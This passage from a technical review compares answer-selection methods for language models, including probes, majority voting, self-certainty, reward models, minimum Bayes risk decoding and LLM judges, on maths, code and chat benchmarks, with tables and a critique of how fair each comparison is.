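Selecting answers with the probe was 2.5 points more accurate than greedy decoding, a relative improvement of 12%, and 1.7 points more accurate than voting. K measures how often a right answer outranks a wrong one in pairwise comparisons, but a selector succeeds only if a right answer outranks every wrong one. If a right answer outranks 95 of 100 wrong answers, K is 0.95 and the selector still returns a wrong answer. For 56% of questions, none of the samples was right, so no selector could have succeeded. Adding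 the missing reference answers to the samples raised the probe's accuracy by another 8.3 points. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of the right samples the probe failed to pick were lucky guesses.

The comparison leaves out selection by P(True), although P(True) had the highest K of the other scores. The probe may also have learned something about the form of the answers. Every right answer in its training set matched the reference wording, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature. The reference answers that Gekhman and colleagues added to the test have the same kind of wording. They compared the probe with choosing the most probable answer, which rules out one shortcut, but they did not test a classifier that uses only the text.

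### The surface-feature control

Kirin ran such a test on whole responses. Ouro-RLTT answered each logic question four times, and a probe picked one response using the responses' hidden states. A second selector used only a response's length, one ratio of lengths, whether the response contained a final-answer line, and whether it had hit the token limit. The table shows how many times each selector chose correctly on the test questions that had both right and wrong responses.

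| | First pool (39 questions) | Second pool (32 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick, expected | 23.0 | 20.7 |
| Surface features only | 35 | 24 |
| Probe | 34 | 27 |

In the first pool, the probe was far better than chance but no better than the surface features. Of the 39 questions, 34 had at least one response from which a program could not extract an answer, usually because the model had run out of tokens. On 26 of those 34, every other response was correct. A program can discard unfinished responses without any training, so comparing the probe only with a random pick would have overstated what the probe adds.

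For the second pool, Kirin resampled each question until it had four responses with an extractable answer, without checking whether the answers were right. The probe still beat a random pick. It also beat the surface features by three questions, or 9 percentage points, but the interval runs from −6 to +25 points, so the test is too small to show whether the hidden states added anything.

Subhnil and colleagues found a small advantage for the probe on a larger scale. Their baseline used eleven text features, such as the number and length of sentences and how often the model checked its work or went back a step. It reached an AUROC of 0.78 with the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.77 with the larger one, while the probe reached 0.81 with both. These comparisons are across questions, so they do not show how much the probe would help in choosing between candidates for the same question.

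Li and Zhu report a much larger gap. Their text-only verifier had an AUROC of 0.519 within problems, far below every version that used hidden states. But 0.519 is close to chance, so beating that verifier is a weak test. In Kirin's test on the first 48 tokens, a fine-tuned language model that read only the text ranked 72% of pairs correctly, close to the probe's 74%.

### New subjects, harder questions and later models

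Most of these results come from test questions that resemble the training questions. Guo and colleagues trained a separate probe for each dataset, and the test facts in *Inside-Out* belong to the same four types as the training facts. Such tests show that a probe works on new questions of a familiar kind, but not whether it works on a new subject.

A probe can fail when the responses it ranks differ in kind from those it was trained on. Kirin trained probes to rank finished answers from public datasets on maths, coding, logic and two other areas. When Kirin used them to predict which of the model's own responses were correct, their AUROC was between 0.35 and 0.48, at or below chance, though the test had only 16 questions. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* describes a similar failure with image captions. One scoring head learned to tell human writing from a model's, and on a benchmark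 where models had written both responses in every pair, it tended to score the worse response higher.

Harder questions also seem to weaken the signal. When Kirin moved to logic questions with longer proofs, the AUROC across questions fell from 0.777 to 0.683 under the same labelling rule, even with a newly trained probe. Part of the fall may come from the narrower range of difficulty, because recognising hard questions raises the AUROC less when all of them are hard.

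Probes transfer best between versions of the same model. Kirin's probes, trained on Ouro-RLTT to rank finished answers, also worked on the two earlier versions it was developed from, with accuracy within 2.8 points of probes trained on those versions. The early-token test did not carry over as clearly. On one of the earlier versions, a new probe ranked 57% of 102 pairs correctly, which could be chance. An unrelated model has different hidden states, often of a different length, so the old weights do not apply to it. A developer who switches to one needs to train a new probe on labelled answers from that model.

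### Is a probe a small reward model?

There is a strong case for calling a labelled probe a reward model. Guo and colleagues and Li and Zhu use that name for their own methods. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also uses it for a method that keeps a Gemma 2 model fixed and scores response a to prompt x as θ · h(x, a), where θ is a list of weights learned from preferences. This is the linear probe's formula without b and σ, which don't affect the ranking. Li and Zhu also train with the standard reward-model objective, the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability that the right candidate beats the wrong one. Like any reward model, a probe learns whatever separates the labels, including length or authorship.

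One argument against treating a probe as an external reward model is that it reuses numbers the generating model has already computed. Guo and colleagues' probe for Llama-3.1-8B is also much smaller, with about 270,000 parameters, while the reward models they compared it with have between 6.7 and 13 billion. It was trained on 6,000 questions per dataset, with eight answers each, while those reward models needed between 80,000 and 750,000 questions.

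A probe could also use information about an answer that is missing from the answer's text and is therefore unavailable to a separate reward model. *Inside-Out* offers some evidence of this for short factual answers, but in Kirin's tests on reasoning, most of the information the probe used was also available from the text.

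## How these selectors compare with reward models on maths and code

A program can check the answers to most maths and coding problems, so researchers can count how often each selector returns a correct candidate and compare it with a reward model. The published results conflict. Majority voting scores four points below a reward model in one table and six points above one in another. Much of the conflict comes from how researchers set up their comparisons.

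### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison requires all the selectors to choose from the same candidates, because a model's accuracy varies by chance from one set of samples to the next. In Choi and Li's tests, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 300 maths problems had a standard deviation of 1.7 points over 16 runs. Two runs therefore often differ by two points or more, which is as large as many of the gains reported in papers on selection.

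For a fair comparison, the reward model has to suit the task. If a selector beats a reward model trained on chat preferences when both are tested on competition maths, that is weak evidence that it could beat one trained to check maths.

Researchers also have to choose a selector's settings on questions outside the test set. If they try four settings on the test questions and report the best result, the selector's score is partly due to luck. A reward model without such a setting is tested only once, so it doesn't get the same advantage.

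Results should include oracle selection and a random pick, to show how much a selector could gain. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) drew five answers to each of 500 MATH problems from GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. A random pick was right 93.9% of the time and oracle selection 95.6%, so a perfect selector could gain only 1.7 points. Oracle selection can overstate the room for improvement, because it benefits from lucky guesses. On a question with four options, five blind guesses include the right answer 76% of the time.

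### A maths reward model on maths and on code

Kang and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing from one pool of answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The comparison included the 7-billion-parameter process reward model for maths and a 3-billion-parameter outcome reward model, which scores only whole responses. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Selector | GSM8K, n = 8 | GSM8K, n = 64 | CRUXEval-O, n = 8 | CRUXEval-O, n = 64 |
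|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 82.08 | 82.08 | 42.93 | 42.93 |
| Process reward model | 93.48 | 95.15 | 47.53 | 48.61 |
| Outcome reward model | 88.57 | 89.91 | 42.00 | 39.62 |
| Majority voting | 89.42 | 90.99 | 47.58 | 50.42 |
| Universal self-consistency | 87.32 | 85.65 | 43.78 | 41.25 |
| Self-certainty | 87.32 | 88.90 | 45.38 | 45.83 |
| Rank-weighted voting, suggested p | 89.57 | 90.95 | 47.94 | 50.85 |
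| Rank-weighted voting, best p | 89.57 | 91.07 | 47.94 | 51.23 |

On GSM8K with 64 candidates, the process reward model made 4.9 errors per 100 questions and voting made 9.0. On CRUXEval-O, a benchmark for predicting Python outputs, voting was 1.8 points more accurate than the reward model, probably because of how the reward model was trained. The reward model raised accuracy over the first answer by 13 points on maths but by only 6 on code.

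The outcome reward model was less accurate than voting on both benchmarks, and on CRUXEval-O its accuracy fell as the number of candidates grew, which is consistent with overoptimisation. Neither reward model was built for code, so the comparison doesn't show that voting beats reward models on code in general.

The last row favours rank-weighted voting because Kang and colleagues used each benchmark's results to find the best exponent p for that benchmark. With 64 candidates, it was 0.3 on GSM8K and 2.0 on CRUXEval-O. Their rule of thumb for large pools, p = 1.2, gives 90.95% on GSM8K, slightly below plain voting. The choice of p doesn't affect the comparison with the process reward model, since plain voting also scored lower than that model on GSM8K and higher on CRUXEval-O.

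### A second table, without voting

Choi and Li used the same process reward model on maths, with 16 candidates for each of 300 problems. They tested code on HumanEval without a reward model, because they considered none good enough for the task. The Llama column for code uses CodeLlama-7B, an older model.

| Selector | Maths, Qwen | Maths, Llama | Code, Qwen | Code, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
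| Average single response | 70.98 | 38.75 | 69.89 | 18.29 |
| Language model as judge | 74.67 | 38.67 | 65.24 | 7.32 |
| Lowest perplexity | 78.00 | 48.00 | 73.17 | 33.54 |
| "Self-certainty" | 67.00 | 27.33 | 55.49 | 4.27 |
| ModeX | 78.00 | 49.33 | 75.61 | 32.32 |
| Best-of-16 with the reward model | 82.00 | 63.00 | – | – |

The reward model beat ModeX by 12 problems out of 300 with Qwen and by 41 with Llama, the weaker generator, whose responses were correct only 39% of the time. Agreement is less useful when correct answers are scarce, while a reward model can still give a high score to a single correct solution.

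The table probably understates how well selection can work without a reward model, because it leaves out majority voting, which is possible with maths answers. In Ontalvilla and colleagues' test with Llama on MATH, voting on final answers beat comparing whole responses by eight points. The table also omits oracle selection, so it doesn't show how much more accurate the reward model's selections could have been.

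The CodeLlama column is unreliable. Choi and Li report a standard deviation of 15 points between single-response runs. With 164 problems and an average of 18%, random sampling alone would give a standard deviation of at most about 3 points. Something else must have differed between the runs, so the average single response is a poor baseline.

### Why the two papers disagree on self-certainty

In Kang and colleagues' tests, self-certainty always beat taking the first answer. It also beat greedy decoding on LiveCodeBench with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and a Qwen coding model four times as large. In Choi and Li's table, self-certainty does worse than a single response in every column, including by 14 points on code with Qwen.

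The two papers probably computed different scores. Choi and Li describe self-certainty as choosing "the output with the lowest negative log likelihood", which is the most probable response rather than the one whose next-token distributions are furthest from uniform.

If Choi and Li added up the log-probabilities without dividing by length, their score would favour short responses. Suppose one candidate has 300 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.2, and another has 80 tokens with an average of −0.5. Their totals are −60 and −40, so the shorter candidate scores higher even though the model was less confident in its tokens. Dividing by length would have given the same ranking as perplexity, but the two rows differ widely.

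The chosen programs also scored low on BLEU, which penalizes outputs that are too short. Qwen's scored 5.4, against an average of 7.9. This fits the explanation but doesn't confirm it, because a wrong program of any length may have little in common with the reference solution.

Other tests suggest that self-certainty is a weak but not harmful selector on maths and science questions. Komiyama and colleagues averaged Kang and colleagues' self-certainty score over each response and used it to choose among five candidates in eight combinations of model and benchmark. The chosen responses scored between 0.8 points below and 2.5 points above a random pick. In two of the eight combinations, self-certainty and the random pick have identical averages and margins of error, which may be a copying mistake.

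With 256 responses per question, *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports 73.85% for the most self-certain response and 79.63% for rank-weighted voting on the same responses. Voting therefore adds 5.78 percentage points over self-certainty alone.

### Reasoning models and general-purpose reward models

Komiyama and colleagues' main comparison used reasoning models from 2025, with five candidate responses per question, and included a 70-billion-parameter reward model that ranked ninth on a public leaderboard. AIME 2025, a maths competition, has 30 problems, and GPQA-Diamond has 198 science questions.

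| Selector | MATH-500, GPT-OSS-20B | GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS-20B | AIME 2025, Phi-4-reasoning | AIME 2025, Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 93.91 | 67.65 | 63.96 | 86.04 |
| Self-certainty | 93.50 | 67.65 | 63.12 | 87.50 |
| 70B reward model | 94.21 | 68.38 | 70.42 | 89.38 |
| The model as its own judge | 94.31 | 69.14 | 72.92 | 88.13 |
| Majority voting | 95.31 | 70.07 | 76.67 | 88.75 |
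| Oracle selection | 95.56 | 85.98 | 85.00 | 92.71 |

Voting beat the reward model in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was Qwen3-30B on AIME 2025, where the reward model led by 0.6 points, well within the margin of error. That margin covers only the variation between 16 repeated trials on the same questions. Each of the 30 AIME problems is worth 3.3 points, so a different set of problems could change which method leads.

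All the selectors chose from the same answers, and the tables include oracle selection. But the reward models were general-purpose, so these results show that voting beats a good general reward model on competition maths. They don't contradict the maths-trained process reward model's lead in the other two papers.

Comparing selectors at a fixed number of samples also ignores that voting can stop early. Komiyama and colleagues keep sampling until there is strong evidence that the leading answer is the one the model is most likely to give. On MATH-500, drawing an average of three samples per question was as accurate as always drawing ten, and an average of about ten was as accurate as always drawing a hundred. The reduction in tokens is smaller, because the method stops earliest on easy problems, which have short solutions.

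### Stronger generators and fixed checks

A better generator also changes how well a verifier works. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, studied this with published samples and verdicts from 26 models. He modelled a system that tests every candidate and returns a random one of those that pass. Let p be the probability that a candidate is correct, t the share of correct candidates that pass and f the share of wrong ones that pass. With n candidates, the system succeeds with probability

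[tp / (tp + f(1 − p))] · [1 − (1 − tp − f(1 − p))^n]

The second factor, the chance that at least one candidate passes, approaches 1 as n grows. Accuracy therefore levels off at the first factor, the share of passing candidates that are correct.

Iyengar measured f on HumanEval, using the benchmark's original tests as the verifier and a larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. Across 17 models, wrong programs from more accurate models passed the original tests more often. The rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.97. The correlation was 0.95 across ten models on MBPP, another set of short programming problems. These results confirm an earlier finding by Stroebl and colleagues (2024). A likely reason is that a strong model's wrong programs fail only on unusual inputs, which a short list of tests often misses.

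A stronger model can have a higher f, the share of wrong programs that pass, without a lower limit on accuracy, because it also writes fewer wrong programs. If every correct program passes, a weak model with 30% of its programs correct and an f of 1.5% has a limit of 97%. A stronger model with an f of 31% has the same limit if 90% of its programs are correct, but its limit is 58% on a problem where only 30% are correct. False passes therefore lower a strong model's limit most on problems where few of its programs are correct.

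Reward models can avoid part of this problem because, unlike a fixed set of tests, they have a threshold that can be reset for each generator. Iyengar compared the wrong MATH-500 answers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with those of an 8-billion-parameter one. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed the larger model's wrong answers more often. When he reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of 19 did, which is what chance would give. The larger model's answers scored higher overall. A uniform rise in scores wouldn't change the choice made by best-of-n, which compares scores within one generator's pool.

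Asking more judges doesn't reliably help. Of 11,015 wrong answers on MATH-500, a third were judged correct by at least six of eight language models. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of using one changed final accuracy on MATH-500 by at most 0.3 points, but raised it on GPQA by up to 4.8 points.

The best verifier also differed between these benchmarks. Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers into one score, picked a correct answer 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, against about 81% for the judges. On GPQA it did so about 43% of the time, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge's verdict.

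Most of these data are old. GPT-4o was the strongest model in the HumanEval test, so the 31% may not apply to the coding models of 2026. The direction of the trend is a reason to retest a verifier whenever the generator changes.

### When each kind of selector wins

The outcome for each question depends on how many samples are correct and how the wrong ones are distributed. Komiyama and colleagues list how often Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, solved each AIME 2025 problem in 160 attempts. The last column of the table uses the observed share of correct attempts as the true probability.

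| Problem | Correct attempts out of 160 | Most common answer | Chance of a correct answer among 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | Correct | Over 99% |
| 10 | 58 | Correct | Over 99% |
| 22 | 45 | Wrong | Over 99% |
| 13 | 5 | Wrong | 87% |
| 28 | 1 | Wrong | 33% |
| 15 | 0 | Wrong | Unknown |

The most common answer was correct on 25 of the 30 problems. With enough samples, voting solves all 25, so a reward model can only match it or replace a correct answer with a wrong one. On problems 22 and 13, the samples usually include correct answers, but these are outnumbered. A reward model that scores them highest would solve both problems, while adding more votes would not help. On problem 15, there may be no correct answer to select.

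The correct answer wins a vote when it is more common than any single wrong answer, even if most samples are wrong. GPT-OSS-20B solved problem 13 in only 20% of its attempts, but the vote was correct because no wrong answer was as common. It solved problem 30 in 16% of its attempts, and the vote failed because the wrong answer 188 was more common.

A reward model therefore gains on some questions and loses on others. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) calls it a rescue when a method replaces a wrong majority answer with a correct one, and a regression when it does the reverse. If the vote is right on a share m of questions, a method beats voting when

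(1 − m) · (rescue rate) > m · (regression rate)

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) trained models with self-consistency as the reward and then drew 32 samples per problem. On questions where the majority had been wrong before training, a process reward model chose a correct answer 15% to 21% of the time, depending on the training method, which gives an idea of realistic rescue rates. At a rescue rate of 20%, a reward model beats majority voting only if it overturns fewer than 20% of correct majorities when the vote is right on half the questions, or fewer than about 2% when the vote is right on 90%. This is one reason reward models can help weak generators more than strong ones.

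A selector can also rescue a problem only if at least one candidate is correct. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* found that a lack of correct candidates limited selection on competition maths with three open reasoning models. In that situation, a better generator or new attempts would help more than a better selector.

Using a language model as a judge involves the same trade-off. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) compared selectors on identical pools of eight candidates. Among the questions it classed as majority-correct, voting did better than the judge's first choice on 17.6% and worse on 8.7%. Combining the judge's rankings with the vote beat voting alone by about seven points overall, mostly by selecting correct answers that had been outvoted.

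Whether the reward model can make those rescues depends on how well it suits the domain. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) notes that best-of-n is often nearly perfect with perfect rewards but much less accurate with real reward models. The process reward model beat every alternative on the maths it was built for but lost to voting on Python outputs. Without a suitable reward model, voting is the stronger default when answers can be matched. A capable reasoning model can also compare its own solutions. In the test by Toshniwal and colleagues, repeated comparisons by QwQ-32B beat both voting and a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

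Developers can measure these conditions on a small labelled set before choosing a selector. Iyengar drew about 32 samples per task on half the tasks, estimated the generator's and verifier's error rates, and used them to choose how many samples to draw and how much to verify. On the remaining tasks, these choices came within 0.8 points of the best in hindsight, while every fixed rule he tried lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. The labelled set has to come from the same model and kind of task, or the measured error rates may not apply.

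## Typical and good responses in chat and instruction following

A request for advice, unlike a maths problem, can have many good responses and no single correct one. A selector based on agreement then returns a typical response, and whether that response is good depends on what the untypical responses are like.

Suppose a user writes that the neighbour upstairs plays the piano late at night, and asks what to do. The model gives five responses:

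- A: Speak to her politely and suggest some quiet hours
- B: Raise it calmly and agree on a time when she stops
- C: Have a friendly word, and write to the landlord if it continues
- D: Ask when she needs to practise, tell her which mornings you start early, and offer to share the cost of a felt mute for the piano
- E: Bang on the ceiling until she stops

The user would rate A, B and C at 6 out of 10, D at 9 and E at 1. The similarities in the table are invented, but they are the kind an embedding model might produce. The last column is each response's average similarity to the other four.

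| | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.8 | – | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | – | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | – | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | – | 0.15 |

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding returns A. It rejects both the bad response and the excellent one because neither resembles the rest. The five responses have an average rating of 5.6, so returning A gains 0.4 points over a random pick, while returning D would have gained 3.4.

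If D had been a second bad response, rated 1, a random pick would average 4.0. Returning A would then gain 2.0 points, the most any selector could achieve. If E had instead matched D's actual rating, a random pick would average 7.2 and returning A would lose 1.2 points. Choosing by agreement therefore helps when the unusual responses are mostly bad.

### The case for the typical response

Choi and Li assume that typical responses are good. They argue that good responses to one prompt may differ in wording but have similar meanings, while errors tend to be isolated. When they compared the news summaries that ModeX chose with those it rejected, the rejected ones often left out key words, contained mistakes or repeated themselves.

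Their printed example is less reassuring. The chosen summary dates the origin of life to 3.8 billion years ago and its evolution into complex forms to 4 billion years ago, which is impossible. The rejected summary is wordier but has no such contradiction. A response can be close to the others overall and still contain an error that they don't.

With Llama and 16 candidates, ModeX reached an average ROUGE-1 score of 35.8 on the summaries, compared with 34.0 for a single response and 35.7 for best-of-n with a reward model. But ROUGE and ModeX both rely on shared words, so the metric may be biased toward ModeX.

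Typicality should also help with instructions that set explicit requirements. Suppose a user asks for a reply in French, under 50 words, that does not name the product. If each sample meets each requirement independently with probability 80%, only 51% of samples meet all three. Let the similarity of two responses be the share of requirements that both meet or both miss. A response that meets all three then has an expected similarity of 0.8 to another sample, while one that misses one requirement has 0.6. With enough samples, MBR decoding therefore returns a response that meets all three.

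The same calculation favors responses that miss a requirement if the model usually misses it. If the model has a 40% chance of meeting each requirement, the response with the highest expected similarity misses all three. Real similarity measures are also much cruder than this one. Embedding similarity would change if a reply were in the wrong language but might hardly change if it ran ten words too long.

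### The case against it

A consensus score ranks responses by how typical they are of the model's output, but the best response may not be typical. On a maths problem, the model's most common answer can at least be fully correct. For advice, an essay or a product name, people often want something better than the average attempt.

The model can also respond differently from people. Eikema and colleagues point out that a model in a conversation might put most of its probability on statements, whereas people would also ask questions or make offers. A good adviser might ask the piano player's neighbour whether the two neighbours are on speaking terms. If only one sample in twenty is a question, a selector based on agreement will almost never return it.

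People also disagree about what makes a response good. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, argue that human preferences are too varied for one model's opinion to represent. They cite a finding that ChatGPT aligned strongly with American culture and adapted less well to others. If nine samples in ten give brief advice, MBR decoding returns brief advice, regardless of how many users want it. A reward model trained on pooled ratings has a similar weakness because it learns one ranking for everybody, but that ranking at least comes from people's choices.

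### Comparisons with a reward model

Jinnai and Ariu compared MBR decoding with best-of-n on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of user instructions. They drew 128 responses to each instruction from Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, and excluded tokens with a probability below 1%. MBR decoding used the cosine similarity of text embeddings as its utility function, and best-of-n used an open reward model called SteamSHP-Large. Another reward model, OASST, scored the chosen responses. MBR decoding scored lower than best-of-n. It scored higher only when they weighted the similarities by SteamSHP's scores, which requires a reward model.

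Excluding unlikely tokens during sampling may have reduced the possible gain from MBR decoding. Many of the strangest responses begin with an unlikely token, so they were never among the candidates.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues ran a larger comparison with the same embedding model in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025). They drew 128 responses per prompt from another version of Mistral 7B. The prompts were 805 instructions from AlpacaFarm and 1,000 each from two Anthropic sets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. They ran best-of-n with each of five reward models. A sixth, Eurus-RM-7B, judged which of two responses was better, with ties counting as half a win. Each cell gives the percentage of wins against best-of-n, first for a random response and then for MBR decoding.

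| Reward model used by best-of-n | AlpacaFarm | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 20.5 / 36.0 | 23.6 / 41.4 | 26.7 / 40.8 |
| SteamSHP-Large | 30.3 / 42.8 | 23.7 / 39.2 | 52.7 / 57.4 |
| SteamSHP-XL | 29.4 / 40.8 | 15.1 / 33.2 | 46.3 / 50.7 |
| PairRM | 27.1 / 39.1 | 23.3 / 40.0 | 28.0 / 42.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 3.0 / 13.0 | 0.8 / 6.1 | 7.1 / 14.8 |

MBR decoding did better than the random response in all 15 comparisons, by 4 to 18 points. The typical response is therefore better than an arbitrary one by this judge's standard, as expected if many unusual responses are bad. But MBR decoding won more than half of its contests against best-of-n in only two of the 15 comparisons.

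Both of those wins came on the harmlessness prompts, against the two SteamSHP models. MBR decoding uses no reward model, so its choice for each prompt is the same in every row, and differences within a column come only from the strength of its opponent. SteamSHP-Large was a poor selector on the harmlessness prompts, where even a random response beat it more often than not. Against OASST, PairRM and RM-Mistral-7B, MBR decoding did about as well on harmlessness as on the other prompts, so the results do not show that typicality especially suits prompts where the aim is to avoid a bad response.

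### What a reward model can show as a judge

Both studies used one reward model to score the responses chosen by another. If the two models share a flaw, such as overrating confident or long responses, the flaw raises best-of-n's scores but not those of MBR decoding. The comparison may therefore be biased against typicality.

Ichihara and colleagues measured how closely each selector's ranking of responses matched that of the judge, Eurus. On AlpacaFarm, the rank correlation was between 0.29 and 0.39 for four of the reward models, and MBR decoding won 36% to 43% of its comparisons with them. For RM-Mistral-7B, the correlation was 0.62, and MBR decoding won only 13% of comparisons. The results fit either of two explanations: RM-Mistral-7B is much better at recognising quality, or it and Eurus learned similar preferences. Ichihara and colleagues chose Eurus for its high correlation with human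 preferences on a public benchmark of reward models.

Another of their methods gives a hint about the judge's taste. It ranks responses by

R(x, y) − β / |y|

where R is the reward score, |y| is the number of tokens in the response and β is a setting. The penalty falls mainly on short responses. With β = 20, a response of 20 tokens loses a full point and one of 200 tokens loses a tenth of a point. This method did at least as well as ordinary best-of-n in 14 of the 15 comparisons and won up to 54.8% of the time. The added term depends only on the token count, so the judge seems to penalise short responses more than the selectors do. Some of that may be justified, because a very short reply is often unhelpful.

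A different judge could reverse the narrow results, such as the 43% against SteamSHP-Large on AlpacaFarm. It is less likely to reverse an 87 to 13 loss, although a shared bias may account for part of that margin. Human ratings of the same response pairs would show how much.

### Better measures of similarity

The weakness may lie in embedding similarity rather than in MBR decoding itself. In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) used a language model judge as the utility function, scoring one response with another as the reference. On AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, this substantially beat greedy decoding and MBR decoding with word overlap or embeddings. It also beat best-of-n with judges that scored each response without a reference. The gains held for generators with up to 70 billion parameters, even when the judge was much smaller.

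Such a score need not be symmetric, which may explain part of the gain. Embedding similarity is the same whichever response comes first, so a difference between A and D lowers both their scores equally. A judge could give D a high score against A because D covers A's advice and improves on it. Suppose the judge gives D 0.9 when A, B or C is the reference, and all other scores stay as in the table. D's average rises from 0.30 to 0.70 and the method selects D, so selection now depends on quality as well as agreement.

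Using a judge also makes MBR decoding depend on an external model, which it otherwise does not. Comparing every pair of 30 candidates in both directions takes 870 judgements per prompt. Eikema and colleagues say this requires too much computation to do during generation, and note that Wu and colleagues approximated the method by distillation, training a model in advance on the selected responses.

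Eikema and colleagues looked for cheaper changes to the similarity measure that would stop MBR decoding from returning a mixture of two kinds of response. They tried three:

- Cut-off: replace every similarity below a threshold with a small constant or zero.
- Clustering: group the responses by form, then run MBR decoding within the largest group.
- Structure embeddings: multiply each similarity by a second one, from an embedding model trained to recognise forms such as lists and paragraphs.

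On their artificial sets of responses, the chosen response was the best of its kind 28 to 39 percentage points more often with clustering and structure embeddings. They then drew 30 responses per prompt from OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and used BERTScore as the basic similarity measure. Prometheus, a 7-billion-parameter judge, compared the chosen responses with responses from an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval and from GPT-4o on MT-Bench. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the chosen responses won.

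| Benchmark | Ordinary MBR | Cut-off | Clustering | Structure embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 96.5 | 96.1 | 97.0 | 96.1 |
| MT-Bench, single turn | 76.3 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 78.8 |
| MT-Bench, several turns | 71.3 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 74.4 |

The 13.7-point gain is the largest in the table, but it amounts to only 11 questions because MT-Bench has just 80. On the multi-turn version, the same method scored one question lower than ordinary MBR decoding. AlpacaEval leaves almost no room for improvement because the older model loses nearly every time.

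The scores are high enough to raise doubts about the judge, since a 13-billion-parameter model is unlikely to give better responses than GPT-4o to three-quarters of the questions. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that such judges may favour longer or more elaborate responses. The table also omits scores for a randomly chosen response, so readers cannot tell whether ordinary MBR decoding improved on a single sample. The changes did not help more on prompts with more varied responses, although the theory behind them suggests they should.

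These changes would not help a response like D get selected. With a threshold of 0.5 and a constant of zero, D's average in the piano example falls from 0.30 to 0, because all its similarities are below the threshold. Clustering would leave D outside the largest group. Both methods avoid selecting a bad compromise between two common kinds of response by giving rare kinds even less weight.

### Self-judging and confidence in chat

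A model that judges its own responses could in principle recognise D, since it reads each response for its content. But on MT-Bench, none of the 14 models that Jiang and colleagues tested did significantly better than picking at random. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and reasoning models have since become better at comparing their own solutions in maths. It is not yet clear whether the same holds for advice or writing.

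There is even less evidence for using confidence scores in chat, since Kang and colleagues tested self-certainty on maths and code. When a model gives advice, high confidence may mean only that the wording is familiar, as Oh and colleagues suggest it did in their agents' polite conversation. If the same is true of chat, self-certainty would rank A above D for much the same reason as consensus does.

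Small trained selectors look more promising but need training data. *Language Ranker* (2025) describes a ranker with about 0.3 million parameters, close to the size of Guo and colleagues' probe. With this ranker, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B had a length-adjusted win rate of 46.3% against the instruction-tuned version on AlpacaEval, where 50% would mean the two were equal. This result reflects both the base model's own ability and the ranker's contribution.

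None of these studies has people rate the responses that consensus, self-certainty, self-judging and a reward model pick from the same pool of chat samples. Such a test would also need to include a randomly picked response and record each response's length, because length alone can change a judge's verdict.

### Blandness and loss of variety

Scoring responses by agreement penalises specific detail, because details vary between samples. Suppose two responses contain 20 different words each and share ten of them. Their Jaccard similarity is 10/30, or 0.33. If one response adds a worked example with ten new words, the similarity falls to 10/40, or 0.25, even if the example is the most useful part. Leaving out details that the other responses lack can therefore raise a response's score.

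This may be why ModeX chose short, focused summaries. That preference helps with news summaries, which should be brief, but it may not help with a request for a detailed plan. Even for summaries of long reports, Chen and colleagues gained more by prompting for detail than for consistency.

Total probability favours short responses too, while reward models and judges often favour long ones, so switching from a reward model to a consensus or probability score may change the length of a chatbot's replies as well as their quality. A developer can check for this by comparing the average length of the chosen responses with that of all the candidates.

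ModeX-Lite, a faster version of Choi and Li's method, selects for typical responses while the model is still writing. Every 100 tokens, it compares the unfinished responses, splits them into two groups and keeps only the larger. With 16 candidates, this took 9.1 seconds per summary, compared with 11.1 for best-of-n with a reward model. The method relies on weak responses diverging from the others early, which Choi and Li observed in maths. In chat, a response with an unusual opening may be excellent, and the method would discard it before its quality became clear.

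Selection by agreement also makes responses more alike from one request to the next. Suppose 60% of a model's responses to the piano question resemble A, 20% resemble D and 20% resemble E, and the selector returns a member of the largest group, breaking ties at random. Selecting from five samples cuts the share of responses like D from 20% to 12%, and selecting from 64 cuts it to less than 0.1%. The share of responses like E falls by the same amount, which is the benefit of selection. With 64 samples, a user who asks again, hoping for a different idea, will almost always get another version of A.

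Selecting for quality also reduces variety. A perfect judge would return a response like D 67% of the time when choosing among five samples, and nearly always when choosing among 64. It would converge on the best kind of response rather than the most common. For brainstorming or fiction, where users may want several different ideas, selecting for either quality or typicality works against the purpose of sampling more than once.

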